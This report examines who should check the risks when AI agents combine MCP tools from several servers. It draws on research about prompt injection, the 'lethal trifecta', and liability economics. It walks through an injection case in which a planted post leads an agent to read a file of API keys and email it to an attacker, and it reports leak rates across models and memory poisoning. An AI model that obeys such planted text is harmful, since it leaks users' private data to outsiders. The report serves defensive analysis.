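# Who should check the risks when AI agents combine tools from several servers

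## How an agent comes to hold tools from several servers, and who is involved

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can search the web, read files, query a database or send an email. Each of these abilities is a tool, which is a function the model can call. The tools often come from makers who don't know of one another. Some sets of tools are dangerous even though each tool is harmless alone, because together they let an outsider steal private data. There is no settled answer to who should look for such sets, or who should be held responsible for the damage if nobody does.

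The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in November 2024, is the dominant standard for connecting agents to tools. Before MCP, developers wrote a separate connector for every pairing of a model with a data source, so M models and N sources needed up to M × N connectors, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025). With a common protocol, developers implement it once for each model and once for each source. MCP is now clearly in wide use. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), though downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly.

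### From several servers to one list of tools

In MCP, a server is a program that offers one or more tools. It may run on the user's machine, as a file reader does, or on its operator's computers, as the server for the error-monitoring service Sentry does. The host is the AI application the user interacts with, such as the chat app Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. For each server, the host starts a client, a small component that maintains a connection to that server only.

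Each client requests a list of tools from its server. Every entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally states the inputs the tool takes. The host then merges the lists. In the pseudo-code in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host starts with an empty list, adds the tools from each client's server in turn, and registers the result with the conversation. The model works from this combined list. If two servers both offer a tool named `search`, the host has to distinguish them, for instance by putting a server identifier in front of the name.

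From there the model determines the sequence of calls. The host passes it the user's request and the tool list, and the model either answers or names a tool and fills in the inputs. The client forwards the call, the server executes it, and the result goes back into the model's context, the running text it works from. The model may then call another tool, on the same server or a different one, and this repeats until it writes a final answer. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, calls this arrangement "model-controlled". It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

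The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) separated the servers from each other. According to the protocol's architecture page, each server gets only the information it needs, while the host keeps the full conversation and is responsible for policing what passes between servers. Text from one server can still reach another, because the model reads what the first returned and then writes the inputs for the next. A server has little information to help it notice this, since a request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, but no list of the other servers in use.

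In this report, a session is one run of an agent by its host, including the tools available to the agent and everything it has read. This differs from the sessions in earlier versions of MCP, which were a feature of the connection and were removed in the July 2026 version. A combination risk is a harm that becomes possible only because tools from two or more servers are available in the same session.

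### How planted text turns into action

The usual starting point is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in content that the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, explains how this works. Everything the model receives, including the user's request and the contents of web pages, ends up in one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and the model cannot reliably weigh a passage by its source. An agent that summarises a page may therefore follow instructions on the page instead of the user's. This won't happen every time, since the same input can lead to different outputs, so the weakness is hard to test for and a fix is hard to confirm. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where an attacker tries to get the model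 itself to produce embarrassing or forbidden output. Developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that prompt injection isn't their problem.

The agent is in the position of what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The user lets the agent open their files and mailbox, so an attacker who can open neither only has to persuade the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term mainly for a narrower fault, in which an intermediary server logs in to an outside service under one fixed identity and an attacker exploits consent the user gave earlier. That server's developer can fix the narrower fault, but the broader one arises from how the model reads text, which no server developer controls.

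Willison's lethal trifecta is a rule of thumb for when a confused deputy can leak the user's data. One agent should not have private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside all at once. The channel is easy to overlook, because even a tool that only loads images can send data out in the web address it requests. One tool may also supply two of the three. A mailbox reader gives the agent both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the mailbox, so adding one tool that can send data out completes the trifecta.

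The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) wrote in a 2026 post on tool labels that a tool such as `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on what other tools the agent has. They cite researchers who demonstrated a working attack that combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code locally. They concede that a single planted instruction can cause a leak if an agent has unrestricted power to run code, whether or not MCP is involved. In their account, MCP contributes by making it easy for users to assemble such combinations.

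A set of tools can also change after somebody has approved it. Under the specification, a server's tool list may vary over time and the server should announce changes, but only clients that have opened a channel for these announcements receive them. Christian Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can rewrite tool descriptions at any time, while a local server changes only when the user installs an update. The user can then inspect what is new, though Schneider thinks few people do. The malicious version is commonly called a "rug pull", which Gaire and colleagues describe as a developer publishing a harmless server and altering it after people have installed it. Honest updates can have a similar effect. If a note-taking server gains a tool for sharing notes by public link, every session that includes the server gains a new way to send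 data out.

### Three servers and a file of keys

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe a case in which three ordinary servers leak a file of access keys. One server searches a social network, another reads local files, and the third sends email. The user has switched on all three for convenience and asks the host for the latest posts about a security conference. An attacker has already published a post that mentions the conference so that a search will find it. The post also contains text addressed to AI assistants and disguised as routine maintenance.

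1. The model calls the search tool with the name of the conference. The server returns the matching posts, the attacker's among them.
2. The posts enter the model's context, and the model takes the planted text for an instruction. It calls the file reader on the host's own configuration file, which contains API keys, the secret codes with which programs identify themselves to online services.
3. The model calls the email tool, with the contents of the file as the message and the attacker's address as the recipient.
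4. The host shows the user the posts about the conference.

Every server did what its developer built it to do. In Zhao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker cannot break into the host, the model or any server, cannot tamper with the traffic between them, and knows nothing in advance about the victim's files or set-up. The attacker needs a place to leave text where the agent will read it and an address to receive the stolen data. Removing any one of the three servers would stop this leak, because the search tool brings in the attacker's text, the file reader retrieves the keys, and the mailbox sends them out.

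Zhao and colleagues trace the leak to two gaps in MCP's design. MCP does not separate retrieved text from instructions, and it does not enforce least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its current task requires. A search for conference posts requires neither a file reader nor a mailbox, but the model could call both throughout.

The example is constructed, but the team also tested the pattern on real public servers. They built ten chains of three tools, nine of them spanning different servers, and ran each chain ten times in the code editor Cursor with automatic approval on. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs leaked. The chain closest to the example, which combined a web reader, a file reader and Gmail, leaked in eight of its ten runs. The one chain that never leaked had a tool for naming folders in a record collection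 as its only outlet. The team attributed the lack of leaks to how little that chain's three tools had to do with each other.

The risk of a leak depended heavily on the model. When the team ran the chain of web reader, file reader and Gmail in five hosts, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked nothing in 75 attempts each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75. This is encouraging for the first two, but the attempts used only three wordings of the planted text, the same ones for every model, and an attacker targeting a particular model would keep rewriting the text until something worked. A better model therefore seems to make a leak less likely without removing the dangerous combination of tools.

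The user's approval also matters, since someone who sees a request to mail out a configuration file can refuse it. But users don't always review these requests. Zhao and colleagues cite usage figures from Anthropic in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let the agent run every call without asking. In a 2026 blog entry in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison noted that "auto mode", which spares users most approval prompts, had become the default on several plans of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

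### The parties

Eight kinds of actor could have made a difference to the leak of the keys, before or after it happened.

- Server developers write the servers, and where a server is remote they usually run it too. They decide what each tool does and how its description reads.
- Registries are public lists from which hosts and users find servers. Zhao and colleagues drew the sample for their census of public servers from three such lists, PulseMCP, MCP Market and Awesome MCP Servers.
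- Platform operators make the hosts. Anthropic does so with Claude Desktop, Microsoft with Visual Studio Code and Anysphere with Cursor. Usually a platform operator also runs a directory of servers that it has reviewed.
- Model providers train the model that picks the calls, and so influence how often planted text succeeds.
- Scanners are programs, or the firms behind them, that inspect servers or an installed set of tools for risks. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, is one.
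- Deployers choose which servers an agent connects to and put it to use. In a company this may be the IT department, which can also install a gateway, a control point between the host and its servers that logs calls, blocks them or holds them for approval.
- Users make the requests and, if the host asks them, approve the calls. Someone who installs three servers on a private laptop is user and deployer at once.
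- Regulators are public authorities that set duties for the others or enforce them. They never see an individual call.

One company may hold several of the roles in the list. Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic all take part in the working group on tool labels, and the maintainers describe them as companies that build both hosts and servers. Anthropic also created the protocol and trains the model in its own hosts. So a proposal that "the platform" should check combinations and a proposal that "the server developer" should check them may assign the work to the same company. That company can see which tools are present together in a host it makes, but not when it has only developed a server used in somebody else's host.

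### Three senses of responsibility

Responsibility for a dangerous combination of tools can mean three things. The first is a duty to assess what a set of tools makes possible, which may come from law, contract or a platform's own rules. The second is the power to stop a combination, meaning the practical ability to keep it from forming or to break it off midway. The third is liability for loss, which determines who pays for the harm.

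The duty to assess risks and the power to act on them can easily fall to different parties. A scanner firm may owe its customer an assessment under contract but have no means of blocking a call. Parties that can block one often have no duty to assess the risks. In the case of the leaked keys, the host could have held back the email, the deployer could have left the file reader unconnected, and the user could have refused if asked, but that doesn't mean any of them had a duty to work out beforehand what the three servers could do together. The developer of the search tool could at most have filtered suspicious posts, and had no control over the mailbox. GitHub uses its power to limit agents in its set-up for automated workflows, which the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, holds up as an example. The agent's GitHub server can only read, a separate job with its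 own permissions does the writing, and a gateway shows the agent only the tools on an approved list.

Willison argues that vendors cannot protect people who mix tools themselves, so those people have to avoid the trifecta on their own. That was sound advice for users in 2025, but it is weaker as an account of who should be responsible, because being able to disconnect a server helps little if the user doesn't know the combination is dangerous. Gaire and colleagues instead fault the vendors, many of whom enforce no baseline safeguards and leave integrators or end users to secure MCP.

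Whoever owned the keys bears the loss first. Whether they can recover it from the maker of the host or from an employer who deployed the agent depends on contracts and local law. A deployer might be liable for a combination of tools that it never assessed and could not stop once the agent was running unattended.

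## Why approving each server separately does not make the combination safe

A deployer who wants to avoid that liability will probably start by reviewing servers one at a time, approving the harmless ones and refusing the rest. This review would have approved all three servers in the leak of the keys, since none could have leaked anything without the other two.

A security property composes if it holds for a whole system whenever it holds for each part. Freedom from data theft doesn't compose, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a three-element example to prove that safety in general doesn't either. The closure of a set of abilities is found by adding every ability that some rule unlocks once all the rule's conditions are present, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Suppose the only rule is that abilities u₁ and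 u₂ together produce a forbidden outcome f. Then {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, because each is its own closure, but their union is unsafe, because its closure is {u₁, u₂, f}.

The proof depends on the rule having two conditions. If every rule had only one, anything the two abilities could reach together could be reached from one of them alone, and separate checks would be enough. So reviewing servers separately is still worthwhile for dangers that need only one server, such as a programming flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the user's machine. It fails for dangers that need several conditions at once, such as the lethal trifecta, which needs three.

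Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the checking method, concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians knew the effect from rule systems of the 1970s, and security engineers have long studied how attackers combine small permissions into large ones. Spera also found dependencies with several conditions in 42.6% of 900 recorded agent runs from public benchmarks. Such dependencies are evidently common in ordinary tool use, though the figure doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

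### Testing combinations with a model checker

A proof about u₁ and u₂ does not show whether the actual protocols permit such failures. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined five agent protocols, including MCP. They translated the protocol documents into TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them. These steps include actions the protocol allows, accidents such as an expiring login, and actions by an attacker who can plant instructions in web pages and tool outputs. A program called a model checker then explores the possible sequences of steps, here up to 12 operations, and looks for a state that breaks a stated security rule. If it finds one, it returns the shortest sequence leading to that state as a counterexample. The team replayed counterexamples against real software where it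 could.

To study combinations, the team joined two protocol models by a bridge, which stands for the host or whatever else carries text from one side to the other. It then checked five kinds of rule across the bridge:

- Messages stay well formed when they cross.
- When a session or a permission ends on one side, the rights that depended on it end on the other.
- Authority does not grow in crossing.
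- Text from one side cannot authorise actions on the other.
- The logs allow someone to trace the whole path afterwards.

The leak of the keys breaks the fourth rule, since a stranger's post led to the file being read and mailed.

Across eight pairings of protocols, the model checker found counterexamples to 30 of 43 rules. For MCP paired with MCP, where servers are chained together, it found counterexamples to five of seven. Four tests of that pairing, which included running the real software kit, produced four findings. The motivating example was a reported case in which a web page led an agent to misuse a file converter.

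Zheng and colleagues caution that 30 of 43 is not a failure rate for real deployments, because it depends on which rules they chose to write down. A single counterexample still shows that the modelled protocols allow a bad state. A pass is weaker evidence, since it covers only small models and short sequences. Triples would have multiplied the number of states, so the team studied only pairs, and its models don't cover leaks that need three separate servers.

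*AgentRFC* (2026) reports a similar result. It lists 20 violations in combined protocols that analyzing each protocol separately would not have detected. Its method and some of its conclusions match those of Zheng and colleagues almost word for word, so I would not count it as independent confirmation.

The search server was arguably unsafe on its own, because it passed on a stranger's instructions, so one could still defend approving servers separately. According to Zheng and colleagues, the MCP specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, yet five planted instructions passed through the official software kit unchanged. If every server removed every planted instruction, the attack would fail at the first step. But the search server would have to recognise an instruction in any wording, including one that looks like routine maintenance, without knowing which other tools the agent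 has.

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is supposed to enforce each control. They found no clause stating the rule that fetched content must not authorise file reads or outgoing messages, and nothing in the MCP software kit that enforces it. They conclude that no protocol owns the security of the bridge. That is slightly too strong for MCP, whose architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing boundaries between servers, although the host has no specific rule to apply.

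### Why a proof for the whole session is missing

A deployer would ideally have a theorem stating that if each server meets some standard, every combination of them is safe. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, list this as the first of seven open problems. Their framework, MCPSHIELD, describes an MCP system as a sequence of states, each recording the active connections, what each agent knows and what it is permitted to do. They define four security properties:

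- Tool integrity means that a tool's definition at each call is the same as the one the user approved.
- Data confinement means that information never flows from a more restricted zone to a less restricted one unless someone has explicitly authorised it.
- Privilege boundedness means that an agent's permissions never exceed what it was granted and what its tools declare.
- Context isolation means that what an agent learned from one server does not influence its calls to another without authorisation.

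Acharya and Gupta's example of a dangerous chain combines a tool that reads files with a tool that sends email. Tool integrity holds because neither definition changes. Privilege boundedness also holds, because the tools declare both permissions and the user granted them. As defined, then, this property doesn't prevent such chains, although Acharya and Gupta say it does. Data confinement fails if somebody has marked the file as more restricted than the mail server. Context isolation fails too, but it would also fail when a user asks the agent to email a colleague a summary of a file. Somebody has to decide which flows between servers are legitimate, because the formalism cannot determine this.

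MCPSHIELD bases part of the decision on a table that lists, for every ordered pair of tools, whether to allow, deny or audit the use of the second after the first. For 30 tools, the table has 900 entries. Denying email after a file read can stop the leak of the keys, but it also stops the user from emailing any file. The table cannot express the narrower rule that email is forbidden only if the agent has read both a private file and text from a stranger.

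Cryptographers have a framework, universal composability, for proving that a protocol stays secure when it runs alongside others. Acharya and Gupta say such proofs don't carry over directly to MCP, because its tools communicate partly in natural language and the model that connects them may respond differently to the same input. Spera's counterexample also shows that safe servers don't always make a safe session, so any useful theorem needs an extra condition, such as a host that enforces a particular rule about flows. Nobody has built MCPSHIELD. The figure of 91% for its coverage of known attack types comes from matching planned defences to a list of 23, and Acharya and Gupta call it theoretical.

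Checking a whole session directly, instead of reasoning from its parts, cannot always establish whether an agent is safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs some program p and, if p ever finishes, runs a dangerous program. The agent is safe exactly when p runs forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it runs forever, so no algorithm can determine for every such agent whether it is safe. With fixed limits on memory and running time, an algorithm can always find the answer, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that no known method stays fast as the agent grows.

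The result rules out a perfect checker for agents that can run arbitrary programs, but not a useful one. A checker that always gives an answer has to make mistakes, though its designer can choose to have it flag some harmless sessions and miss no dangerous ones.

### Counting the combinations

An alternative to approving each server separately is to test combinations of tools, but a session can have too many to test them all. A session with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 tools make 435 pairs, which a reviewer could check in a little over seven hours at one minute each. But 30 tools also have 2³⁰ subsets, about a billion, and a program that checked one every second would need 34 years.

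Testing tools in pairs is not enough. In the leak of the keys, the search tool and the file reader cannot send data out, the file reader and the mail tool bring in no text from strangers, and the search tool and the mail tool cannot read private data. Each pair passes, but all three tools together can leak the keys. For this kind of theft, testing every set of up to three tools is enough. The trifecta has three parts, so any session that contains it has a set of at most three tools that contains it too. A session of 30 tools has 4,525 such sets, compared with about a billion subsets of all sizes.

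A registry has more combinations to check because it doesn't know which servers its users will connect. With 1,360 public servers, there are 924,120 pairs and about 418 million triples. One census of public servers used 675 seconds of machine time on a single server. At that rate, checking every pair would take about 20 years of machine time, even if a pair took no longer than one server.

A thousand machines working in parallel could test all the pairs in about a week, which a large company could afford, but testing the triples would take the same machines about nine years. Each additional server would also add 1,360 pairs, which would take one machine more than ten days to test, and each update to a server would require testing all its pairs again.

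Large counts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Servant, Stalker, Predator* (Noever, 2025) describes 36,585 pairwise combinations as "each potentially weaponizable". That is every possible pair of 271 tasks (271 × 270 / 2) from a public benchmark, such as planning a route or finding a café. The tasks fall into only six categories of service, so many of the pairs combine two tasks from the same category. If the danger comes from which services an agent can combine, there are 15 pairs of different categories to examine.

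Noever did not test the 36,585 pairs. By his count he ran 95 tasks, though the rows of his results table add up to 100. Fifty were web searches, 35 concerned locations, and only 15 used more than one server, five for each of three combinations. The success rate was 80% for tasks that joined weather and maps, 12% for those that joined a browser and maps (which he counts as partial successes), and zero for those that joined search with the note-taking service Notion. Success meant completing the benchmark's ordinary task, so these rates do not measure how often an agent would do harm.

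Noever reports that security researchers built harmful chains without setting off alerts, but he doesn't say how many attempts they made or how many succeeded. The most detailed attacks are invented scenarios modelled on the film *Se7en*. He leaves the systematic testing of combinations to future work. His paper is useful as a collection of possible harms, but it does not demonstrate its claim about every pair. He also argues that defenders must watch all 36,585 combinations at once, which is true only if each one needs its own test.

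### Labelling each tool once

It is possible to avoid testing each combination by recording what each tool contributes. Give every tool t a set of capability labels L(t), chosen from three:

- P, if the tool can read private data
- U, if it can bring in untrusted content
- O, if it can send data out

A session with tools t₁ to tₙ then gets an alarm exactly when

**L(t₁) ∪ L(t₂) ∪ … ∪ L(tₙ) = {P, U, O}**

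The symbol ∪ means the host pools the labels. The host goes through the list once and stops when it has found all three labels, so 60 tools take at most twice as long as 30. If the user connects another tool, the host adds its labels to the pool and checks again.

Consider an agent with some of the following tools:

| Tool | Labels |
|---|---|
| `search_posts` | U |
| `read_file` | P |
| `send_email` | O |
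| `convert_currency` | none |
| `read_mailbox` | P, U |

The first three tools reproduce the leak of the keys. `search_posts` and `read_file` together give {P, U}, so the host raises no alarm, and the other two pairs among the three also lack one label each. With all three connected, the pool is {P, U, O} and the host raises the alarm. Adding `convert_currency` changes nothing. Removing any one of the first three clears the alarm and would also have stopped the leak.

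Once the agent also has `read_mailbox`, removing `search_posts` no longer helps, because strangers can also write to the mailbox. Removing `read_file` no longer helps either, because the mailbox also holds private data. Only `send_email` supplies the outlet, so that is the tool to disconnect or put behind an approval step. The host can therefore find where a single change would be enough by counting how many tools supply each label.

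In Spera's terms, the rule works because it needs only one minimal unsafe set, meaning a dangerous set that becomes safe if any member is removed. Willison's rule of thumb provides that set, {P, U, O}. To confirm that a set is minimal and unsafe, a program computes its closure, and then the closure with each member removed in turn. The paper's own algorithm for closures makes this fast, although Spera states that the confirmation is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method. Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is harder because there can be so many. If an outcome has 20 conditions and either of two abilities can meet each of them, there are more than a million. Checking a session against a short list of unsafe sets is quick once the list exists.

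Under the formula, approving servers separately would work if a deployer refused every server with an outlet, because the pool could then never contain O and any combination of approved servers would pass. Refusing every source of private data or every source of untrusted content would have the same effect. So a standard for single servers can guarantee that no session has the trifecta, but only by excluding one of its three parts from every session, which for most users means losing something they wanted an agent for.

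Labelling takes much less time than testing pairs. At 675 seconds per server, a registry could analyse 1,360 servers in less than 11 days on one machine. But it would have to do most of the work itself, because developers rarely describe their tools in this much detail. In a sample of 1,856 MCP tools, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found only 325 that used any of the protocol's optional annotations.

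Software can assign some labels automatically, but not reliably. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes an analyser that read the code of a purpose-built test tool and identified its file access, network access and command execution in under two seconds. In another test, the same kind of analysis missed all seven JavaScript servers, and the auditors detected them only by running them in an isolated environment. A missing label is the worse kind of mistake here because, if the analyser overlooks the only outlet in a session, the pool stays incomplete and the host reports no problem.

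### What the labels miss

Some labels depend on how the deployer has configured a tool. A file reader should be labelled P if it can open a home directory, but not if it can open only a folder of published manuals. A mail tool that can write only to the user's own address is hardly an outlet. The label L(t) should therefore be L(t, d), where d is the configuration in a particular deployment. A registry has one label per tool for all deployments, so its maintainers have to guess d. Assuming the worst case raises false alarms, while assuming the typical case misses dangers in unusual set-ups.

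Checking each session separately can also miss an attack. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page in one session and saves a summary to the user's notes. In a later session, it opens the notes and has access to an email tool. A host that labels the notes only as private data assigns the later session {P, O} and raises no alarm, although the notes now contain the attacker's text. Acharya and Gupta call this kind of attack memory poisoning, and it is one of the two attack types that even their planned architecture does not cover. The host could label any storage U if an agent has written to it after reading untrusted content, but it would have to keep that label between sessions.

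Data theft is also only one kind of harm. An agent that reads a stranger's text and can delete files can do damage without private data or a way to send data out. To catch this, a host would need a fourth label, D for destructive actions, and a second unsafe set, {U, D}. Adding a set is easy once somebody has thought of it, but some of Noever's scenarios would be harder to express as sets. In one, an agent works out where a person goes and whom they meet from many innocent-looking searches for restaurants and routes. Every tool might use only public data, and no outsider would have to plant anything. I don't see how a short list of labels would distinguish this from planning an evening out.

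The main practical difficulty may be the number of alarms. Suppose each label applies to one tool in ten, independently of the others. The probability that a session with n tools contains all three labels is then (1 − 0.9ⁿ)³, or about 7% for five tools, 28% for ten and 88% for thirty. Real labels are not independent, and their true shares could be higher or lower, but sessions with more tools will still tend to trigger more alarms, because adding a tool can complete the trifecta but never undo it.

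Users will have good reason to want many of these flagged sessions. An assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's files, and sends replies has all three labels by design. The alarm is correct that a leak is possible, but it doesn't measure how likely one is, and a host that blocked every flagged session would block this assistant too. If the host only warned the user, the warning would appear in nearly every large session, and users would soon learn to click past it. Finer labels would help, such as separate ones for mail to known colleagues and mail to any address, but whoever assigns them has to know who the colleagues are.

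## Who is best placed to check: information, control and incentives

A deployer knows who its colleagues are, which a platform operator usually doesn't know. The operator's host has the combined tool list, which no server developer can see. So whoever checks a session must get some information from somebody else or do without it. The table lists what each party can usually see and change if it holds only that role.

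| Party | Server code | Tool descriptions | Full tool set | Sensitivity of the data | Running session | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server developer | Its own | Its own | No | Rarely | Calls to its own server | Its tools, and which requests they refuse |
| Registry | If published | For listed servers | No | No | No | Which servers it lists |
| Platform operator | Sometimes, in a review | Yes, through the host | Yes, through the host | Only if told | Yes, through the host | Defaults, warnings, approval prompts, blocks |
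| Model provider | No | Yes | Yes | Only what the text reveals | The text sent to the model | How the model reacts to planted text |
| Scanner | If published or supplied | Yes | If it runs on the deployer's machines | Only if told | Only if calls pass through it | Nothing, unless the deployer lets it block |
| Deployer | If published | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it keeps logs or runs a gateway | Servers, permissions, gateway rules |
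| User | If published | If the host shows them | If the host shows it | For their own data | What the host displays | Requests and approvals |
| Regulator | On demand | On demand | On demand | On demand | No | The duties and penalties of the others |

The host program reads the tool list and the conversation, but if it runs on a laptop, it may never send them to the platform operator that made it. In that case, the operator can act on a session only through code it wrote in advance. That code can count capability labels, but it can't easily determine whether an email to an unfamiliar address is part of the user's normal work.

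Burgess (2026) points out in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that the model keeps no memory between exchanges, so the agent has to describe the situation again each time. A model provider that runs the model on its own computers therefore receives the tool list and the planted text together.

The deployer has the fewest gaps in information and control. It picks the servers, knows the data and can read every tool description. But many deployers have nobody on staff who can judge those descriptions.

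### The cheapest party to act

When more than one party could have prevented an accident, lawyers and economists have long held that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The idea of this "least-cost avoider" comes mainly from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates it with a loss of 100 that an injurer can prevent for 10 and a victim for 20. If either precaution is enough, only the injurer should act, because the victim's precaution would cost another 20 without adding any safety.

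Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of an article in the Yale Law Journal, proposed a test meant to spare courts applying this idea from working out the cost of every precaution. Under the usual test for negligence, named after Judge Learned Hand, a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court ask only which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on the result. They concede that one party may be better at comparing and another at acting, in which case the court has to weigh the two advantages. Combination risk often involves such a split, since a scanner firm may be better than the deployer at judging a set of tools, while only the deployer can disconnect a server.

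They also point out that the cost of a precaution has to be divided among all the accidents it prevents. A device that costs $100 and prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident. A platform operator can write a label check once and ship it in every copy of its host, while deployers who each develop the same check must each pay its full cost. This is probably the best economic argument for placing the duty on platform operators. It applies only to the part of the check that is the same for every deployer, which doesn't include knowing which folder holds a client's files.

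Blaming the user can even discourage others from taking cheaper precautions. In Calabresi and Hirschoff's example, the injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the victim loses all compensation whenever their own precaution would have cost less than the accident, the injurer may save the $5 and rely on the victim to spend $50, which is $45 more than necessary. A platform operator could reason the same way if courts always blamed users for mixing tools. Calabresi and Hirschoff would blame victims only if their precaution would have been the cheaper one.

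### When two parties should both take care

Shavell thinks it can be misleading to look for the one party who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, because in most accidents both sides should take care. In his main example, an accident causes a loss of 100, and taking care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2. For AI agents, the injurer would be a platform operator and the victim would be a deployer whose own data leaks. Shavell's numbers are not based on real leak rates.

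| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Deployer only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Platform operator only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

The best outcome costs 11, and whether the parties reach it depends on the liability rule.

- With no liability, the operator does nothing. The deployer bears its own losses and spends 2 to lower them from 15 to 12, so the total is 14.
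- Under strict liability, the operator pays for every leak however careful it was, so it spends 3. The deployer expects full compensation and does nothing, and the total is 13.
- Under a negligence rule, the operator pays only if it took less care than the court requires. It spends 3 to escape an expected bill of 12. The deployer then bears what remains and spends 2 to lower it from 10 to 6, which brings the total to 11.
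- Strict liability also reaches 11 if a careless deployer forfeits compensation.

A rule that makes platform operators pay for everything would be better than no rule, but it would remove the deployer's reason to tell the host which data is private.

The negligence rule also has weaknesses. To set the right standard for one party, a court generally has to know what care would cost both parties and how much it would help. Courts also leave out of the standard any precautions they can't observe, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror (Shavell's example) or, for a host, perhaps how diligently engineers correct wrong labels. An operator would then build the warning a judge can see and neglect the labels behind it. Strict liability avoids this because the operator pays for the leak whatever caused it.

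A negligence rule also doesn't limit how much people do a risky activity. In another of Shavell's examples, people would ideally do an activity twice, but those who meet the standard of care do it three times because they don't pay for the harm it still causes. An operator that meets its standard would likewise have little reason to discourage users from connecting one more server.

### Why each party waits for another

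The deployer in the table takes some care even without liability because the data is its own. If the data belongs to its customers and nobody has to compensate them, neither party gains by spending on care, and the total cost goes back up to 15.

Splitting losses equally doesn't reliably solve this. Suppose a court makes the operator and the deployer each pay half of every loss, whatever they did. Acting alone, the operator would have to spend 3 to lower its half from 7.5 to 5, and the deployer would have to spend 2 to lower its half from 7.5 to 6. Each would pay the full cost of its own precaution but get only half the benefit, so neither has an incentive to act first. Even if one party is certain the other will take precautions, it only breaks even by taking its own.

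In practice the parties know less about each other than this. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone, such as a drowning watched by bystanders on opposite banks of a river. If neither knows what care would cost the other, neither can predict whom a court will hold responsible. If one takes care, the expected liability of both also falls, so each is tempted to leave the precautions to the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the result a tragedy of common safety.

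They find that fines work better than liability here, because a party that breaks a rule of conduct pays whether or not an accident follows and gains nothing from the other's caution. They assume an ideal regulator and set aside problems such as capture by industry. A fine also needs a rule that somebody can check. "Warn the user when the connected tools complete the trifecta" might be such a rule, but "assess your combinations" doesn't specify what would count as a breach.

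Their model fits stopping the leak of the keys, which either the host or the deployer could have done alone. It fits the assessment beforehand less well, because the host's tool list and the deployer's knowledge of its data are more useful when combined. That is closer to Shavell's case of joint care. Duties to stop a leak can therefore overlap or fall on one party, but a duty to assess must ensure that both kinds of information are combined.

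*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) extends this reasoning to the longer chain behind an agent, which includes the suppliers of data, models and tools, application developers, deployers and human supervisors. Whoever bears the loss will invest in preventing it, and a party that the liability rule doesn't cover will invest too little in the part it controls. Darapaneni and colleagues think current rules get this wrong, because the supervisor who approves the final step may have to answer for an error while the designer of the retrieval or memory component that caused it does not. For the leaked keys, this would mean blaming an employee who clicked "allow" on an email.

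Darapaneni and colleagues reason from economics and don't measure what any party spends. Their argument doesn't imply that everyone in the chain should pay. Liability can encourage care only in someone who can take a useful precaution and has enough money to fear a judgment. Making the developer of a currency converter pay for a leak elsewhere in the session would mainly discourage people from writing currency converters.

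### Users, agent makers, or whoever has control

Willison argues that vendors cannot protect people who mix tools, drawing on how vendors fixed earlier leaks. In products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, vendors usually blocked the route data escaped through. A company can do this when it controls every route, but the fix can still fail. Copilot trusted Microsoft Teams addresses, for example, and a researcher found one that forwarded data to other sites. A user who adds servers from several makers also adds routes that no single vendor has examined.

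He is equally doubtful about "guardrail" products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. This is a strong argument against any vendor's guarantee of safety, but a weaker one against a warning from the host, because the host can detect that a session has the whole trifecta without having to recognise planted text.

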